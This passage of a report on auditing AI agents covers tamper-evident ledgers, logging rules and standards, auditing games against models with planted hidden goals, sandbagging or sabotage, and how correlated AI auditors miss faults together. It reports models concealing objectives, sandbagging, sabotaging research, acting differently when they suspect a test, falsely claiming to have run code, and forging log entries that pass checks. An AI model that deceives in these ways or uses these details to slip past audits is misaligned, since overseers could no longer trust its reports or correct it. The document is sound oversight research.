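| Panels of three people reading the log | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the ledger | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The people read a different set of records, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. The best AI reader did only somewhat better than the people. If one record in five were false, a reader who trusted the records in which the panels found nothing wrong would be mistaken about 15% of the time, compared with under 1% for records that matched the ledger.

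The comparison also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those that request several actions at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs. The logs looked complete and orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had the ledger.

These results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes. On an earlier set, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 sound records until the researchers exempted more kinds of text that a harness may legitimately add. When they gave an AI model the rules and asked it to insert false entries, all 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. A small change to the rules then stopped all 50 attempts in the next round but caused some false alarms.

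A harness could also give the model false results, for example by reporting that a failed test had passed. The false result would then appear in both the log and the record of the model's messages. Dai and colleagues built this case, and the other part of the ledger revealed the discrepancy all 11 times because it had recorded that the test program ended with an error. Like the paper ballots in a software-independent voting system, this evidence did not depend on the software being checked. Whoever runs the ledger could still falsify it. To check for this, the researchers obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 exchanges in one set of runs, and every copy matched the ledger.

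### Rules, standards and certificates

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. It was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026. According to National Law Review, an amendment that came into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

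Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. An agent that emails legal documents may not count as high-risk, since that classification depends on how the agent is used.

Standards bodies are working on the details, mostly in drafts that bind nobody:

- The IETF's agent identity draft requires audit records to show signs of any tampering. Its minimum fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient, so a log could meet the minimum and still not show where an email went.
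- A draft submitted to the IETF goes further. It calls for evidence that makes omissions detectable and that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another draft, covers how agents could pass audit information along with their requests.
- NIST published a draft in July 2026 on documenting AI models and datasets, and left whole systems to future work. An older NIST security catalogue already calls for separation of duties and for protecting audit records from unauthorised changes, as *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes.
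- An international standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft in August 2026.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that whoever operates a system coordinating several agents be responsible for keeping their records consistent, including across organisations. This would help with delegation, provided that operator is not also under suspicion.

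Agent certification is at an early stage. The best-known AI certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI, not what a particular agent did. AIUC-1, a commercial standard for agents launched in 2025, is linked to insurance, so the insurer has a reason to keep dangerous agents from being certified. The most useful evidence would show whether certified agents lead to fewer claims than similar uncertified agents.

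Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a "Trust Certificate" that approves, conditionally approves or rejects a specific version of an agent after simulated tests. Their test scenarios, generated from a formal description of an industry's rules, covered 48% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33% for a common method based on imaginary users. The improvement over asking a model to write the tests was not statistically reliable. In a trial at a Vietnamese bank, the simulations did reveal a real fault: an agent had missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. This is encouraging, but more than half of the requirements were left untested, and one success is not enough to tell how many faults the tests would miss.

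Levy and Berger propose repeating the checks of an agent on a schedule and whenever its model or tools change. Their prototype gave the expected answer in all six scenarios they tried, but they wrote the scenarios themselves and did not measure how many faults it would miss.

### Privacy, storage and intentions

Detailed logs can be a security risk. Khan and Kumar found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records from 16 of their 45 sessions. A second record held by an outsider would give thieves another copy of such strings to steal, along with any customer data the agent had read. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents by default and lets the owner disclose single events to an auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) recommends protecting only the most important records in this durable way, because stronger evidence usually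 means keeping more data for longer.

Storage is a smaller problem. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed to be about as large as the logs it checked, though the way they stored it made it nearly three times as large. Khan and Kumar's was a fifth the size of the original transcripts, because it recorded that events had happened without storing their contents. That is better for privacy, but an auditor could not learn from it what an email said. Deleting old entries to save space is riskier, since nearly half of the data in their sessions would have fallen outside a tool's two-megabyte limit on history.

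No log fully reveals why an agent acted or why a person approved the action. The Singapore Consensus recommends recording an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. This may help investigators, but the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that led it to act. An approval record shows that someone signed in and approved a file, but not that they read it or understood the consequences, and a person who approves dozens of requests a day may stop checking them. A firm could measure this by occasionally inserting requests that a careful person would refuse and counting how many are approved.

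## Whether auditors can find hidden faults in AI models, and AI systems as auditors

Planting bad requests among genuine ones tests how carefully people approve an agent's actions, and researchers test auditors of AI models in much the same way. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault, such as a secret goal, and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. The organisers know the fault, so they can measure directly how often auditors find it. If they also include models without hidden faults, they can count false alarms.

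### A model with a secret goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. The team taught a model about errors that reward models supposedly make, and trained it to exploit some of them and to keep this secret. For example, the model recommended bottled water too often. It also exploited errors it had never been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a few separate habits.

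Four teams had up to three days to investigate. Three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and failed. This fits the assumption behind the AI Assurance Levels that deeper access lets auditors find more. But the teams may also have differed in skill, and they audited only one model. The game also included no sound model, so it could not show how often the same teams would have wrongly reported a fault in one.

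People cannot play such a game twice, because they already know the answer, but AI auditors can start afresh as often as the researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may overstate the investigator's ability, since Anthropic had also used this game to develop it.

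### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) increased the number of models audited from one to 56 in *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in four models, using different training methods. They also trained all the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

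The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone. The most useful extra tool, which fed the model many varied scraps of text and showed how it continued them, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for reading the model's internal workings helped less, and they tended to lower the success rate on the hardest models to audit. Unlike the AuditBench investigator, the teams that won the earlier game also had the training data, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

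Some tools revealed a fault that the investigator failed to recognise. For example, one model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described exactly this, but investigators who read them mistook it for flattery.

The success rate depended heavily on the training method. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51% on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, and nobody knows which group a real model with a natural fault would resemble. The scoring is also generous, because an investigator counts as successful even if it submits nine wrong guesses along with the right one. A developer would then have to work out which guess to believe.

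### Games with sound models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also measured false alarms in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it can, which could hide a dangerous ability. The auditors received five models, two that sandbagged and three sound ones with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, the auditors had caught one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. Tossing a coin for each model would have done better on average. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed but still misjudged three of the five.

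One technique that did work was training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer, which restored its full performance every time. This sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. But a developer who only wants accurate test results could train every model this way without checking which ones were sandbagging.

Anthropic's auditors did much better against an easier target. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. An AI auditor tested these three and two models without this fault, producing about 2,100 transcripts for each. A researcher who audits Anthropic's models before release reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours.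 Catching all three saboteurs is encouraging, but an audit that catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three about one time in 20. Treutlein and colleagues also stress that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch.

Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied that harder problem in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. AI companies increasingly use AI to do research, and a model could corrupt the results. A human expert played the part of such a model, carrying out 10 research projects honestly and then producing 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors conducted 104 audits of the records. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time, could rerun the experiments, and had help from AI.

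At one threshold of suspicion, the auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the sound ones. If a record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged before the audit, a clean report would lower that chance only to 42%. If one record in 100 were sabotaged, about one in 60 flagged records would actually be sabotaged.

AI auditors working alone seem to have done better, although they could not run experiments:

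| Auditor | How often a sabotaged record looked more suspicious than a sound one (chance is 50%) | Planted flaws fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 59% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73% | 32% |

With only 22 records, the AI systems' lead could still be luck. Neither kind of auditor found most of the flaws. The saboteur had planted 33, and no human or AI report fully identified 13 of them. Five of those 13 were serious enough to distort a project's main conclusion. In one record, four of five people fully identified the same serious flaw, but none of the five noticed two others. An auditor who finds one fault therefore has little reason to assume it is the only one.

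One person did all the sabotage, so another saboteur might be easier or harder to catch. More time might help, though the auditors were only slightly more accurate after 90 minutes than after 30, and that improvement may have been due to chance.

### Planted and natural faults

The experimenters can count misses only because they planted the faults themselves, and a planted fault may not resemble one that arises naturally. It may be easier to find, because training a model narrowly to misbehave can leave traces in its internal workings that an auditor's tools detect. Such training can also damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 models that other researchers had released with planted decision rules. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted fault.) The models' written reasoning scored 47% on a scale where 100% means that a judge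 cannot tell it from the original model's.

Damage to a model can make it harder to audit too. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models more gently, one tool for reading their internal workings improved most on the models that had recovered the most general ability. Other features of these games also put auditors at a disadvantage. Experimenters often train a fault in directly, so the model never reasons about it in writing, whereas a model that had worked out its own plan might write down reasoning that an auditor could read. In Anthropic's game, even the sound models misbehaved more than the company's released models do, which made the sabotaging models harder to spot.

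Sometimes a planted fault barely shows. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly displayed their planted behaviour. If an auditor reports nothing wrong with one of the other six, the auditor may have missed the fault, or the model may barely have it.

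Kane and colleagues also tried their method on natural faults. One is the tendency of a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to claim that it has run code when it has not. Ordinary test prompts do not reveal this, and other researchers had needed a very large search to find prompts that do. Kane and colleagues instead trained the model briefly on examples of the behaviour while letting only a small share of its parameters change, because a model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour faster. With 5% of the trainable parameters free to change, the model reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced. It reached 0% for two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

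This is useful because the auditor does not have to know what triggers the fault. However, the auditor must already suspect the behaviour in order to write the examples, and Kane and colleagues have not tested the method in a realistic audit.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, just as a factory in Gujarat could run its filters properly on the day of an audit. One model that Anthropic had set up as a saboteur received an improper order to release another AI model. Its written reasoning raised the possibility that the order was a test and that refusing might lead to more freedom later. The model then refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

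More realistic tests should help, but they are not simple to build. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an AI auditor's results can depend on the background material it receives. In one pairing of auditor and model, AI judges rated the auditor's scenarios slightly less realistic when it was given a real codebase, with the average score falling from 7.8 to 7.4.

### Reading every record

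An AI auditor can read far more than a person can. A human auditor looking for one fraudulent payment among 8,000 might sample 60, while an AI system could examine them all. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes checking AI agents' actions continuously, using small "audit agents" that read a signed record of each action and demand an explanation when one looks suspicious.

Suppose that an AI auditor reads all 8,000 payments, has a 50% chance of recognising the fraudulent one and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Its detection power is much higher than the sample's, which is less than 1%, but it also produces about 80 false alarms that someone has to investigate.

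An AI auditor can also find evidence of a fault that its overall results then fail to show. In Anthropic's game, the AI auditor's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually recognised the sabotage when it summarised single transcripts, but the final report omitted those findings, and thousands of milder oddities outweighed them in the averages. The human researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues think the AI auditor could have identified the saboteurs without human help if the sound models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones.

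A more basic worry is that the auditor and the auditee may be versions of the same model, or may have learned from similar data. The auditor might then fail to flag the auditee's mistakes. In a 2024 study cited in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Koki Wataoka and colleagues measured a related bias. When GPT-4 acted as a judge, it preferred text that it would itself have written, a preference that would make an auditor a poor judge of work by a copy of itself.

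*Automating ML for Science* (2026) gives some contrary evidence. Its default auditor, a Claude model, checked whether AI agents, some of them also Claude models, had cheated on research tasks. Auditors from three companies' model families re-examined 40 of the runs, and the researchers found no sign that any auditor favoured its own family. People also agreed with the auditor's verdict in all 15 reports they inspected. These results are reassuring about obvious cheating, which the auditors were looking for, but less so about subtle faults. Agreement in 15 out of 15 reports is also compatible with an error rate as high as 18%.

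### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced the same problem long before AI auditors existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two versions should both fail on only one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs. Most versions rarely failed, but different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Jack Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software,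 quotes their conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

They limited this conclusion to the one problem they had studied. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later concluded that minor changes in how the teams worked would probably not reduce the shared failures much.

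This can happen even if the programmers don't copy one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each version still fails on one input in 1,000, but two versions fail together on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as independence predicts. Auditors with nothing in common can miss the same difficult fault for this reason, and there are further reasons why auditors built on the same AI model might miss it together.

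### How many opinions a panel is worth

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, by Ghanem and Al-Bander, applies this lesson to AI auditors. It uses a standard formula from survey sampling. If n auditors' misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that the auditors always miss the same faults, the panel carries as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

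independent auditors. Nine auditors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8. However many more the company adds, the panel will never be worth more than two. This is close to a real measurement that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about two independent votes. Those judges were scoring text, though, and auditors might be more or less alike.

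The formula describes how much a panel's average opinion can be trusted. To find the chance that every auditor misses a fault, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model of common-cause failure from reliability engineering. Let g be the chance that a shared cause hides the fault from all the auditors at once, and q the chance that each auditor misses it otherwise. Then

chance that all k auditors miss it = g + (1 − g) × q^k

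If g is 20% and q is 30%, one auditor misses the fault 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% of the time. More auditors help at first, but the shared cause soon accounts for nearly all the remaining risk:

| Number of auditors | All miss it, with the shared cause | All miss it, if each misses 44% independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 27% | 19% |
| 3 | 22% | 9% |
| 5 | 20% | 2% |

Two independent auditors do slightly better here than any number of auditors with the shared weakness. A company that can afford a second auditor should therefore look for a different kind, such as another company's model, a person, or a simple program that applies fixed rules.

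The 20% floor exists only if there are faults that no auditor on the panel can find. Taiko Toeda, who repeated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, pointed out that data on pairs of auditors cannot show that such faults exist. The faults might instead range smoothly from easy to hard, so that a large enough panel would catch almost all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the point and give an example in which two models make identical predictions for one auditor and for pairs, but not for a panel of nine. One model predicts that the panel misses 4.6% of faults, and the other predicts 0.9%. Researchers would need to test panels of at least three auditors to tell which model is closer to the truth.

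### Grading an auditor's independence

Professional rules usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions:

- **Who controls the auditor?** An agent that reviews itself gets 0. An auditor that a regulator appoints and pays gets 3.
- **What does the auditor share with the auditee?** The same model with the same tools gets 0. An auditor with no learned component in common gets 3.
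- **Who could alter the evidence?** The agent's own account of what it did gets 0. Records that even the AI provider could not fake get 3, and tamper-evident logs without that protection get 2.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator therefore gets 0 if it runs the auditee's own model.

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the scheme with an agent that checks a company's invoices. An internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to repeat the checks, relying on the provider's logs. They calculate that this audit would find and report 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, counting only the kinds of fault it could in principle detect. The figure is based on assumptions, not measurements. They assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, so that it catches only 9.9% of what the first agent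 missed, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out any faults the human auditors would find themselves.

Their reason for using the lowest grade is that a dishonest party needs to defeat only one safeguard. An auditor under the auditee's control can sign anything, whatever model it uses, and a perfectly independent auditor will be misled if someone has rewritten the logs. The rule is right when a weakness is total, but it works less well for partial weaknesses, as their own calculations show:

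| Audit | Control | Shared components | Evidence | Overall grade | Calculated detection of the hardest kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, different technology, protected records | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 52% |
| Outside firm, another company's model, tamper-evident logs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 46% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, provider's logs | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The internal team gets a lower grade than the outside firm but detects more. It gets the same grade as the regulator's auditor, who cannot detect the hardest faults because the provider's logs would not show them. These mismatches arise because a 1 on one question is not necessarily worse than a 2 on another. In these calculations, a 1 for control means the team reports 60% of what it catches, while a 2 for shared components means the auditor catches only 51% of what the auditee missed.

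Averaging the three grades would be worse, since a high grade for control could make up for worthless evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander found that the average overstated an audit's value in 92% of the possible combinations, while the lowest grade did so in 27%. They recommend publishing all three grades. This is sensible, because a buyer who saw only the overall grade could not tell the internal team from the regulator's auditor.

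The pollution audits in Gujarat cast doubt on another assumption in the calculations, that an outside auditor paid by the auditee will report 90% of the faults it catches, while one appointed and paid by a third party will report all of them. With rates that close, changing who controls the auditor gains little. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the factories reported at most 35% of violations. They probably never measured some of the violations they didn't report, but 90% still looks far too high, and the calculations probably understate how much it matters who pays the auditor.

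Ghanem and Al-Bander propose to replace their assumptions with measurements. They would plant known faults in AI agents, then have the agents examined by auditors that share varying numbers of components with them. If the experimenters also varied who chose and paid the auditors, they could compare the two kinds of independence directly.
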